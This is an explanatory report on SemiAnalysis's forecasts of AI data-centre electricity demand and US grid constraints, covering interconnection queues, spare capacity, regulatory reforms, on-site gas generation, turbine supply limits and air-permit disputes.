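# SemiAnalysis and Dylan Patel on US power shortages and China's electricity advantage in AI

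## Who SemiAnalysis is and what it forecast in 2024

SemiAnalysis is a research firm that studies computer chips and the data centres that house them. Its founder, Dylan Patel, is one of the best-known commentators on where artificial intelligence will get its electricity. AI companies train and run their models on many thousands of specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and the biggest new sites draw as much power as a city. In 2024 and 2025 Patel and his analysts argued that the US was running short of grid power for the data centres that American companies wanted to build. They said China had plenty of power but too few good chips, because US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips, their memory and chipmaking tools to Chinese buyers. Patel concluded that China could make up for inefficient chips by using more electricity.

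### The firm and its customers

Patel started SemiAnalysis as a blog in 2020. He had moderated hardware forums as a teenager and worked for two years as a quantitative analyst at a small risk firm. He told partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, in the interview *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, that he had 90 staff by 2026, many of them engineers and many others former hedge-fund employees.

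Most readers know SemiAnalysis through its newsletter, but the firm earns little from it. According to Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor*, an article on an investing app, the newsletter has more than 250,000 subscribers, most of whom read it for free while a minority pay $500 a year. The firm expected revenue above $100 million in 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier, and makes most of its money selling detailed reports and data to technology companies and investment firms.

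One such product is SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, a dataset of the present and future electrical capacity of more than 6,000 sites. Its customers are chip companies, investors and hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta). A second product, the *Energy Model*, compares those sites' electricity demand with the supply from power plants available to serve them. The firm markets it to utilities, equipment makers and investors, and a newsletter subscription does not include it.

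To estimate demand, SemiAnalysis forecasts AI chip shipments from the equipment that chip factories need, the silicon wafers they start and the packaging orders they receive. It then multiplies the number of chips by the power that each chip and its supporting hardware draw. To estimate supply, it counts buildings, listing its sources as property records, power usage, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images. It also reads permits and regulatory filings.

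*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes how the firm used satellite images to check a site in New Jersey, where the developer had promised 100 MW of capacity by the end of 2025. The analysts looked for the chillers that cool the building. A photograph from 15 December showed the second batch still being installed, so they estimated that about 25 MW was working.

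There is much more of this kind of evidence for America than for anywhere else. For its 2024 forecast, SemiAnalysis examined over 3,500 data centres in North America. For China and the other regions, it relied on regional totals from another company, Structure Research, and added notable individual sites.

Patel also has a commercial interest in the subject. In *The Geopolitics of AI Infrastructure*, a June 2025 talk to AI engineers, he mentioned pitching a coal stock to clients and said its price had tripled because of power problems. *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, Brown's profile for the technology news outlet The Information, describes him as a hybrid of media, tech and investing. A forecast of scarcity helps sell an energy dataset, and some of the dataset's buyers trade shares in utilities and turbine makers.

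None of this makes the forecasts wrong. Hyperscalers know their own sites and would notice bad numbers about them. The firm has not always talked up energy investments either. In March 2024 its analysts urged calm among investors who hoped that data centres would raise gas prices. The larger problem is that outsiders cannot reproduce the calculations. The second half of the March 2024 report and parts of later reports on power are behind a paywall, and the full datasets cost extra. Knuhtsen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not disclose their whole method.

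### Power, energy and overheads

A watt measures power, the rate at which a machine uses electricity. A watt-hour measures energy, the amount it uses over time. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Customers pay mostly for energy, but a grid operator has to make sure there is enough power at every moment, including the hottest afternoon of the summer.

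Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, showed how to calculate a cluster's power needs from its chips. Their example cluster has 20,480 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. Each chip draws up to 700 W. Its share of the server around it (ordinary processors, memory, network cards) adds about 575 W, and storage, management servers and switches elsewhere in the cluster bring the total to 1,389 W per GPU. Multiplying by 20,480 gives 28.4 MW of critical IT power, the electrical capacity available to servers and networking, excluding cooling and other overheads.

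The equipment rarely runs at full power, so SemiAnalysis assumed that it uses 80% of this capacity on average. SemiAnalysis then accounted for overheads using power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is all the power entering a data centre divided by the power its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overheads. The forecast used a PUE of 1.25, so each watt used by the servers requires another quarter of a watt for cooling, conversion losses and lighting.

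- Average draw from the grid: 28.4 MW × 0.80 × 1.25 ≈ 28.4 MW
- Energy over a year: 28.4 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 249,000 MWh
- Cost at $0.083 per kilowatt-hour (kWh): about $20.7 million a year

The average draw equals the critical IT power only because 0.80 and 1.25 happen to cancel. If every server ran at full load, the same site would draw about 35.6 MW, and its grid connection would have to allow for that. PUE is also a rough measure because fans inside a server count as computing equipment, so a server that uses a lot of power to cool itself makes the ratio look better than it should.

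### The March 2024 forecast

Patel and his co-authors thought some existing estimates were far too low and others absurdly high. The International Energy Agency had suggested that AI data centres would use 90 TWh in 2026, equivalent to about 10 GW of critical IT power. SemiAnalysis expected AI to need that much power by early 2025. People were also still quoting an old worst case in which data centres would use 24% of the world's electricity by 2030, whereas Patel and his co-authors put the share at 4.5%.

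Their central forecast was that worldwide demand for critical IT power would rise from 49 GW in 2023 to 96 GW in 2026, with AI taking about 40 GW of it. That meant growth of about 25% a year, where the industry had been used to 12–15%. Since most of the new AI clusters were going to the US, American capacity would have to triple between 2023 and 2027. (The rounded figures do not quite fit together: the authors attributed 90% of the growth to AI, which would be 42 GW, slightly more than the total they gave AI for 2026.)

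SemiAnalysis warned of a "real power crunch coming soon" but thought the US was well placed to cope compared with other countries. The US generated nearly 40% of its electricity from natural gas, which it produced in abundance, and its electricity cost $0.083 per kWh on average. The industrial price was $0.092 in China, $0.152 in Japan and $0.18 in the European Union.

The gap in power costs between the US and China was small. The example cluster would cost about $22.9 million a year to power at the Chinese price, $2.2 million more than at the US price. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 80% of the cost of owning such a cluster is capital, mostly hardware. It gave more weight to fuel. China made 61% of its electricity from coal, a problem for any company with a climate pledge, and it could not safely switch to imported gas because so much of its imported fuel passes through the Strait of Malacca,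 which a rival could block.

SemiAnalysis called China "the best country at building new power generation" and wrote that it would probably lead in gigawatt-scale data centres if it could get the chips, which export controls prevented. The firm estimated that without those controls, China would have imported 35–40% of the world's AI chips.

The blanket claim that America lacks power came later, in the June 2025 talk. Patel said that the US did not have enough power for its data centres unless it acted, citing a shortfall of 63 GW, and that China had no such problem. His emphasis had changed since 2024, but the two positions can both be true. The 2024 comparison was largely about the price and security of fuel, and a country can have cheap electricity for existing customers while taking years to connect new ones.

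Even the price advantage now varies by region. SemiAnalysis found that Texas prices have been roughly stable for three years, while households on the grid run by PJM, which serves 67 million people in the eastern US, faced bills about 15% higher in 2026 than before the AI boom. The firm blames most of that rise on the design of PJM's market.

### How the forecast turned out

In *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) quoted the American part of SemiAnalysis's own forecast, in which AI demand would grow from about 3 GW in 2023 to over 28 GW by 2026, and called it "very accurate". They published this assessment on 30 December 2025, before 2026 had begun. They also wrote that the firm had been first to predict a power crunch. That is hard to reconcile with the March 2024 report itself, which opens with a quotation from Elon Musk, who was already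 predicting that AI companies would run out of electricity the following year.

The firm's 2026 figures support the forecast. In March, Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*) that the US would add roughly 20 GW of capacity during the year. In June, *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at 21 GW. Later in the year, on the same podcast (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*), Patel put the AI computing added worldwide at 30 GW, with about 70% of it in the US and less than 10% in China. That also works out to about 21 GW for the US.

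If the US adds 21 GW of AI capacity in 2026, it needed only 7 GW at the start of the year to finish at 28 GW. By Patel's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were using nearly 4 GW in January, and the hyperscalers had large fleets of their own. So 28 GW looks, if anything, low for the end of 2026. But the three counts come from one firm and largely from the same models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

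No outside count measures quite the same thing. Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), a secondary compilation from May, attributes a figure of 103 GW for all the world's data centres to the property company JLL, close to SemiAnalysis's forecast of 96 GW. It also attributes a figure of about 30 GW for AI alone to the research group Epoch AI, below the forecast of 40 GW. But if Epoch AI's figure describes roughly the start of 2026 and most of Patel's 30 GW arrives on time, AI will pass 40 GW well before December.

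S&P Global's 451 Research estimates that US data centres drew about 64.4 GW from the grid in 2025, up 25% in a year. In June 2025 it had forecast 58 GW. The estimate is not directly comparable with the 28 GW, because it includes ordinary cloud computing, cryptocurrency mining, cooling and lighting as well as AI servers. It is still good evidence that demand was exceeding cautious forecasts.

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported a less favourable count by the research firm Sightline Climate, which found that only about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW due to open in the US that year was under construction. Other outlets reported that half of the year's data centres had stalled. Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that satellite images showed more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest hyperscalers alone, and that Sightline was probably tracking big public announcements, the projects most likely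 to slip. They added that their own forecast of hyperscalers' self-built capacity for the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1% in six months. A stable forecast can still be wrong, so the satellite images are better evidence, though only people with access to them can check the claim.

Much of the confusion in these comparisons comes from treating different quantities as the same. The 96 GW forecast in 2024 was for demand, meaning the power needed by the chips and servers that companies were expected to buy. Installed capacity is what finished buildings can supply, which can be less than demand if chips arrive before the buildings are ready, or more if the buildings are finished first. AI accounts for part of either total. Figures also differ in whether they include overheads. Patel's 20 GW for the US is critical IT power, and he told the podcast's host to add 20–30% for cooling and losses,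 which would make it 24–26 GW at the power plant.

The firm's record over two or three years is good, as far as outsiders can check, but its longer forecasts have been much less steady. In June 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that annual US additions would climb from 21 GW to 84 GW by 2030. Even if additions stayed flat until the last year, that would add 168 GW of capacity over five years. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts the entire installed US stock at only 118 GW in 2030, after an upward revision of 52%. On 13 November SemiAnalysis cut its outlook, eleven days after issuing the previous version. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that the firm left 2026 almost unchanged but cut its longer-range forecast of power demand by about a third, largely because it now expected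 future chips to draw less power than it had assumed.

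## Why the US grid cannot connect data centres fast enough

The 63 GW that Patel cited in June 2025 is an estimate of the gap between the power that planned data centres need and the power likely to be available to them. Patel said he had presented it in Washington that February to Energy Secretary Chris Wright and a second official, evidently Interior Secretary Doug Burgum (the transcript has "Bergman"). He compared about 100 GW of new data-centre capacity, which SemiAnalysis was tracking building by building, with 44 GW of new supply on the grid.

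Subtracting 44 from 100 gives 56, not 63. Patel may have rounded the first figure down or allowed for overheads, but he did not explain the difference, and he gave no year by which the gap would open. In estimating supply, he counted the gas plants on their way, made what he called "strong assumptions" about renewables and batteries, and assumed that almost all the coal plants due to close would stay open. These assumptions all add to supply, so a less generous forecast would show a wider gap. He did not mention the grid's existing spare capacity, which would narrow the gap, or growing demand from homes and factories, which would widen it.

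### From request to connection

A developer who wants grid power first sends the local utility a request that gives the site, the number of megawatts and the date each block of power is needed. Engineers at the utility, and often at the regional grid operator, then simulate the network with the new load to find lines that would overload and places where the voltage would sag. If they find any, they list the upgrades needed, such as a new substation or a larger transformer. The developer signs an agreement and puts up money, and the utility builds the upgrades before it approves the site to draw its full load. According to Pandey and colleagues, some grids change so quickly that such a study is out of date before the engineers finish it.

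Much of the delay comes at the upgrade stage. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a utility that promises 500 MW for 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because it cannot get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. Developers increasingly have to post large letters of credit or promise to pay for power whether or not they use it, while the utility often pays no penalty for being late.

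### Why grid operators study large loads so carefully

Supply and demand on a grid have to match almost exactly at every moment. American grids run on alternating current at 60 cycles a second (60 Hz), and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) gives the example of the 2021 Texas freeze, when the frequency dropped below 59.4 Hz. Nine minutes at that level would have triggered a statewide blackout, so ERCOT, which operates the Texas grid, cut power to homes and businesses to reduce demand.

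AI training is a difficult load for the grid because thousands of GPUs work in step. They draw full power while they calculate and much less when they pause to exchange results or save their progress. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts from a cluster of only 24,000 GPUs. These swings take a fraction of a second, but a fossil-fuel plant can change its output by only 5–50 MW a minute. The momentum of heavy spinning generators absorbs small mismatches, but a gigawatt site could produce swings of hundreds of megawatts. Operators can smooth demand by giving idle chips meaningless calculations, though at that scale this would waste tens of millions of dollars of electricity a year. They can also install large batteries, as Musk's company xAI did in Memphis.

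ERCOT's engineers worried more about many data centres disconnecting from the grid at once. When the voltage dips, a data centre's protective equipment can switch it to batteries and then to diesel generators. The servers keep running, but the grid suddenly has too much supply. In July 2024, a faulty power line in Virginia caused 1.5 GW of data centres to disconnect, and the local utility narrowly avoided a major outage.

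ERCOT's engineers calculated in 2025 that one fault in West Texas could disconnect between 1.5 and 2.5 GW. They also found that a sudden loss of more than 2.0 GW in that region, or 2.6 GW across the state, could start a chain of blackouts. The worst case therefore exceeded the regional limit. Heavy spinning machines at each site would reduce the loss to 1.3–1.9 GW. SemiAnalysis put their cost at $10–20 million for a gigawatt data centre, which is very little for a site that costs tens of billions to build. Load swings justify slow, careful studies, but they are not a lasting shortage of power.

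### The queue and its incentives

Data centres and power plants wait in an interconnection queue for study and approval. Pandey and colleagues compare the queue to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A developer who needs one site cannot tell which utility will be quickest, so it files requests with several and later drops the spares. Every request takes up engineers' time, and a withdrawal can force them to redo studies for the projects behind it. As the wait grows, other developers have more reason to file spare requests.

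SemiAnalysis estimates that American utilities and grid operators have received requests to connect about a terawatt (1,000 GW) of large loads, more than the country's peak demand of 745 GW. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests, 68% of them from developers who did not control the land. In Texas, tens of gigawatts of requests were arriving each month, but barely more than 1 GW was approved over 12 months.

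These numbers are better evidence of congestion than of demand. Excluding projects without land, AEP Ohio's 35 GW falls to about 11 GW. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis itself dismissed ERCOT's queue, then 108 GW, as unrealistic because it was full of duplicates. The approvals figure, which the firm credits to an ERCOT task force, is also hard to interpret. Approvals would be low if the grid were full, but also if the operator were sorting through projects that nobody will build.

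New power plants also wait to connect to the grid. Pandey and colleagues, citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, report that most types of plant take about five years from requesting a grid connection to starting commercial operation. That includes construction, so only part of it is time spent in the queue.

The queue has become less of an obstacle in the eastern grid run by PJM. PJM (2025) told federal regulators that by July 2023 it had cleared enough of its backlog to start moving to a faster process. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that the main problem there is now getting approved plants built. About 57 GW of projects have passed their studies and have either signed connection agreements or been offered them. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas, largely because of late equipment or problems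 with permits or financing.

### How much spare capacity is left

The June 2026 grid model covers the supply and demand that Patel's talk left out. For each region, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate headroom, the capacity left over for new customers:

headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserves

Accredited supply counts each plant at the output a grid operator can rely on when power is scarce. A gas plant counts for slightly less than its full output because it sometimes breaks down. Solar counts for far less because the output of every panel in a region falls at about the same time in the evening, so each new solar farm adds less than the one before. Batteries also add less once a region has enough four-hour batteries to cover short emergencies, because extra ones do little in a long emergency.

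The firm expects the US to add over 20 GW of solar and over 20 GW of batteries a year, but less than 10 GW of gas in each of 2026 and 2027. It counts only about 15 GW a year from all new plants as reliable capacity, rising above 20 GW by the end of the decade. New data centres would rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. On these figures, headroom is already near zero and turns negative by 2027. Negative headroom means a region falls below its safety margin, which makes blackouts more likely but not certain.

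The conclusion holds even with a much lower forecast. SemiAnalysis cut its long-range forecast for power demand by about a third in November. If that reduced the 2030 additions to 56 GW, they would still be nearly three times the new reliable supply.

PJM's auctions are a useful outside check. The grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available in a particular year, and it publishes how much capacity it secured. For the year beginning in June 2027, PJM secured less capacity than its reliability requirement, and PJM (2026) announced a slightly larger shortfall for the following year.

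| Year beginning | Capacity secured | Requirement | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 145.8 GW | 152.3 GW | 6.5 GW |
| June 2028 | 149.2 GW | 156.0 GW | 6.8 GW |

Supply grew by 3.4 GW between the two auctions, but the requirement grew by 3.7 GW. High prices did not close the gap. Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* reports that the second auction cleared at the regulators' price ceiling of $325 per megawatt-day.

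PJM may be overstating this shortage. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed PJM's model for SemiAnalysis and concluded that it undercounts the capacity of existing plants by 3.8 GW. They say PJM gives too little credit for the extra power that gas turbines produce in cold air, and for the winter-proofing that owners have done since a severe storm in 2022. Their correction would remove 56% of the latest shortfall and leave PJM about 3 GW short. In June, SemiAnalysis had called the previous year's gap "a physical deficit".

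### How much of the demand is real

SemiAnalysis bases its forecasts on chip shipments and buildings, so speculative requests do not directly inflate them. Real projects can still take years to reach full capacity. *AI energy use*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, includes an April 2026 count of the American sites in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. The sites were due to exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was running, with six more sites under construction.

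Other forecasts are also much lower. In August 2025, S&P Global reported an estimate by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that AI demand was about 5 GW and could pass 50 GW by 2030. Growth of 45 GW over five years would fit within the 75 GW or more of reliable supply that SemiAnalysis expects, unless other customers used too much of it. That estimate now looks too low, since SemiAnalysis expects the US to add about 21 GW of data centres of all kinds in 2026 and attributes most of the demand to AI labs. PJM expects slower growth than SemiAnalysis does. Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, reports that the operator thinks its data-centre demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038.

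Shayle Kann, an energy investor who interviewed Eliahou Ontiveros for Latitude Media, disagreed about supply and offered to bet that the US would add far more generation than SemiAnalysis expects. He guessed about 35 GW a year after discounting solar and batteries. Kann thought the lines, substations and transformers that carry power to a site were a tighter limit than generation. Eliahou Ontiveros replied that both were limits, and that even 35 GW a year was too little for the data centres on the way. If Kann is right, the 63 GW figure understates the problem in some places and overstates it in others, because a region with plenty of power plants may still be unable to deliver another gigawatt to a particular site.

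### Using the grid outside peak hours

A grid has to meet its highest demand of the year, so much of its capacity sits idle at other times. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a February 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, estimated how much new load the existing system could serve if large customers cut their use when power was scarce. It covered 22 regions with 95% of American demand. As Utility Dive reported, these regions could take 76 GW of new load if that load gave up 0.25% of the electricity it would use in a year at full power, and 126 GW if it gave up 1%. These cuts are equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 and 88 hours a year respectively, though partial cuts would last longer. At 0.5%, PJM could take 18 GW and ERCOT 10 GW, S&P Global reported.

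Even the lowest of these national totals exceeds Patel's 63 GW. Interruptions also seem to cost much less than waiting. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing earns $10–12 billion a year, so losing 1% of its hours would cost roughly $100–120 million, while a six-month delay would cost $5–6 billion. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's own AI data centres already aim for only 99% uptime, which allows a similar loss of about 88 hours a year.

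SemiAnalysis accepts that flexible data centres could free up tens of gigawatts, but doubts that many will become flexible soon because of commercial and regulatory obstacles. Flexibility also does not solve transformer shortages, and the spare capacity it draws on can't be allocated again once it is used. The firm's June forecast implies at least 168 GW of new data centres over five years. Duke's 76 GW plus 75–100 GW of new reliable supply would roughly cover that minimum, with nothing left for other customers. The Duke study is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that the US had run out of power in 2025 than against the forecast for 2030.

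### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Energy Department asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, to speed up grid connections for loads of 20 MW or more. According to the law firm White & Case, the main proposals are standard deposits for studies, joint study of new loads and power plants, and a rule that large customers pay the full cost of the upgrades they need. Deposits and upgrade costs would make speculative requests more expensive, while joint studies would let engineers examine several projects at once. PJM (2025) warned that a uniform national process would create its own complications and delays.

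PJM's members produced 12 proposals for handling large loads, but PJM records that none won a supermajority, so its board drew up its own plan in January 2026. On 18 June FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their connection rules. The orders did not themselves change any rules, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes.

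PJM wanted the power to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC found in October that this mandatory flexibility intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory.

Texas has gone further with ERCOT's new Batch Zero process, in force since July 2026, in which engineers study large loads together and limit what each site may draw from the grid. A 1,000 MW data centre with its own new power plant might agree never to take more than 100 MW from the grid. A site without a plant can connect at full size if it lets ERCOT reduce its power use when lines are overloaded. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that ERCOT does not promise a faster connection to sites with their own plants, only more power sooner within the limits of the existing lines. A state law, Senate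 Bill 6, also lets regulators set conditions when a data centre takes over the output of an existing plant, including cuts during emergencies.

In June 2026, FERC approved a PJM fast track for new power plants, with studies that take about ten months. PJM may consider up to ten large projects a year under it (PJM, 2026). In November, PJM proposed a single one-year study for new loads and power plants together (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That would be a large improvement on the old queue, but gas turbines and the transformers that connect power plants to the grid still take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months.

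## How data centres generate their own power

A company that cannot wait years in the interconnection queue can build a power plant next to its data centre. This is on-site generation, also called behind-the-meter power because the electricity never passes through the meter where the site's wires join the public grid. Nearly all of it so far comes from natural gas. A few sites are meant to stay off the grid permanently, but most use their generators as bridge power, running on them until a grid connection arrives and then keeping them as backup.

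### Why speed is worth more than cheap power

The revenue estimate from Pandey and colleagues, $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, works out to $10–12 million per megawatt. Opening a 200 MW data centre six months early is therefore worth:

200 MW × $10–12 million × 0.5 years = $1.0–1.2 billion

Electricity is cheap by comparison. At $0.083 per kWh, the average US price that SemiAnalysis used in 2024, drawing 200 MW nonstop costs about $145 million a year. If on-site power cost twice as much, the extra expense would take about seven or eight years to reach the $1.0–1.2 billion.

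That sum is revenue, from which the owner still has to pay for the chips and the building. Those costs are due whether or not the site has power, so a delay loses most of the revenue and saves little. The calculation is wrong only if the chips or the customers are late too.

By September 2026 the firm was using a much higher figure. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026) wrote that a gigawatt could bring in $100 billion a year, enough to pay back a $5 billion power plant in 20 days. This is what an AI lab can charge for access to its models, while the older figure is what a cloud company charges for the computing. The higher figure can't hold for the whole industry, because the roughly 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the US to add in 2026 would then earn about $2 trillion a year. The lower figure is enough to support the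 case for on-site power.

### How xAI did it, and who followed

In 2024 xAI built Colossus 1, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. It powered the cluster with truck-mounted gas turbines and engines, and avoided the manufacturers' waiting lists by renting them. Solaris Energy Infrastructure supplied the 16 MW turbines, and VoltaGrid supplied 34 engine units.

xAI bought a warehouse for its second Memphis cluster, Colossus 2, in March 2025. By late August it had installed 119 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, according to Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*. They say that Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Crusoe had needed 15 months to get that far. After opposition to turbines in Memphis, xAI put the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit.

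Crusoe then installed ten turbines, totalling 360 MW, at the campus it built for Oracle and OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. In October 2025 Oracle and OpenAI ordered 2.3 GW of gas generation for another Texas campus, in Shackelford County, which Pandey and colleagues call the largest such order up to then. The plant has more than 500 piston engines. In September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues expected the campus to open very soon. For a Meta site in Ohio, the pipeline company Williams combined 15 turbines of three models with 15 small engines. Pandey and colleagues took this mix as a sign that Williams was buying whatever would arrive on time. Even Google, which had been the most reluctant of the hyperscalers, is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one campus.

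### The choice of machine

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a shaft. Jet-derived turbines are aircraft engines adapted to drive a generator on the ground. They can reach full output in five to ten minutes, which makes them useful as backup later. Industrial turbines are simpler, run cooler and take about 20 minutes to start. Piston engines work like car engines but produce up to 20 MW each. Fuel cells combine the gas with oxygen in a chemical reaction, without burning it. The reaction releases carbon dioxide but very little of the pollution that causes smog.

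Utilities usually prefer a combined-cycle plant, which uses a turbine's exhaust to boil water and drive a second, steam turbine. It gets 50–80% more electricity from the same gas than a turbine alone. These are the figures that Pandey and colleagues gave in December 2025:

| Equipment | Cost per kW | Lead time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-derived turbines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | Inefficient below full load |
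| Industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Less efficient and slower to start |
| Piston engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Many units to maintain |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install | High price; cells last 5–6 years |
| Combined-cycle plants (over 60% efficient) | – | About two years or more to build, after a multi-year wait for the turbine | Too slow for most AI projects |

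In practice, the authors found, the supplier who can deliver soonest tends to win the order, almost regardless of the other columns.

### Spare generators and unstable loads

A generator can fail at any time and needs regular maintenance, so a site without a grid connection has to own spares. Pandey and colleagues work through the case of a data centre that needs 200 MW, including cooling.

With 11 MW engines, the site would need 26, or 286 MW in total. Normally 23 of them run at about 80% of full output. If one fails, the other 22 raise their output slightly to cover the loss. The remaining three cover for engines under maintenance or serve as a reserve. With 30 MW turbines, the site would need nine, or 270 MW. Seven run at about 95% of full output, the eighth starts if one of them fails, and the ninth covers for a turbine under maintenance. In a hot climate, where turbines lose power, the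 site may need ten or eleven.

The site therefore buys 35–43% more capacity than it uses. At $1,700–2,000 per kW, the extra capacity costs about $120–140 million for the turbines and $146–172 million for the engines. A public grid needs proportionally fewer spares because thousands of power plants back each other up. PJM aims for a reserve of about 20%. American grids have still delivered power 99.93% of the time over the past decade, or all but about six hours a year. On-site plants also tend to burn more gas per unit of electricity than a combined-cycle plant, and small engines need a lot of upkeep. A fleet of 500 would need about 40 minor services a week.

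This cost gap has narrowed because AI companies now tolerate more interruptions. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the cost of backup diesel generators at about $1 million per MW, so a 200 MW site saves about $200 million by not having them. That is more than the spare turbines or engines cost in the example above.

AI training causes sudden swings in power use, which spares do not help with. Holbrook and colleagues report that demand at Colossus 1 jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft, and that xAI had to install 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the jumps. The swings can also increase pollution, because the emission controls on modern turbines only work properly above roughly half load.

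Fuel cells also need help with sudden changes, usually from supercapacitors, which store a little energy and release it very quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that one 2.45 GW project would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing installation is 58 MW. Solar panels and batteries avoid the fuel problem, but the working example is a small data centre in Nevada, which Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run on 12 MW of solar and used car batteries. It had 99.2% availability over seven months, with the grid as backup.

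### Why turbine makers were slow to expand

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi dominate the market for large gas turbines. By the end of 2025 they were taking orders for delivery in 2028 and 2029, but were expanding cautiously. GE Vernova promised 24 GW a year, which would only return it to about its 2007–2016 level.

Pandey and colleagues trace this caution to two busts. Around 2000, electricity deregulation and excitement about the internet set off a rush of orders, and GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001 alone. Then the dot-com bubble burst, the energy trader Enron collapsed and orders fell sharply. GE's sales recovered to about 20 GW a year between 2006 and 2016, but fell below 10 GW a year between 2017 and 2022. Manufacturers that went through both busts have good reason not to build new factories, because the current boom might end before the factories open.

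The blades are another limit. They have to survive extreme heat and speed, so manufacturers grow them as single crystals of nickel alloy. Only four Western firms make them in quantity, and they also supply jet engines. These firms are much smaller than their customers and would suffer most if the AI boom ended. Some of the blades' ingredients are also hard to get, including yttrium, which China has placed under export controls.

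Six months later, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported that getting round the limits at GE Vernova and Siemens had "proved far easier than many had feared". The big manufacturers had still not caught up with demand. Holbrook and colleagues found in September 2026 that the first free turbine slots were past 2030, and that one buyer had paid 16% above the original price for someone else's place in line. Data-centre developers had turned instead to piston engines, which utilities rarely want and need far less exotic metal. SemiAnalysis counted 12 suppliers with large on-site orders in December 2025 and 22 by September 2026. One engine maker, INNIO, plans to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030.

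Some newer suppliers are unproven. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner, sold Crusoe 1.2 GW of turbines while it was still testing the engine, and aims to make only 200 MW in 2027.

### Air permits

A gas plant needs an air permit. If a plant of this kind could emit 250 tons or more of any one pollutant a year, federal rules require a full review, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that even gas generators with good controls, emitting 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kWh, reach that limit at about 259 MW. A gigawatt plant with the same controls would emit almost four times the limit.

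Developers have tried to keep emissions just below the threshold. For Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI, the developer split the power plant in two and asked for a cap of 248.9 tons on one half, although its turbines could have emitted 521 tons. State officials said they could not enforce a limit so close to the threshold. The developer lowered both caps to 245 tons, but after more than 7,000 public comments it withdrew the plan in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would cut nitrogen oxides by about 92%. The state's Supreme Court then suspended the new permit proceedings in August, and the gas pipeline missed its deadline that month. Permitting is much quicker in Texas, where officials authorised a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in under a month.

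### The dispute over xAI's Southaven plant

xAI avoided the wait for a permit by a different route. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that its turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than 12 months, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports. The civil rights organisation NAACP gave notice in February 2026 that it would sue under the Clean Air Act, and did so in April.

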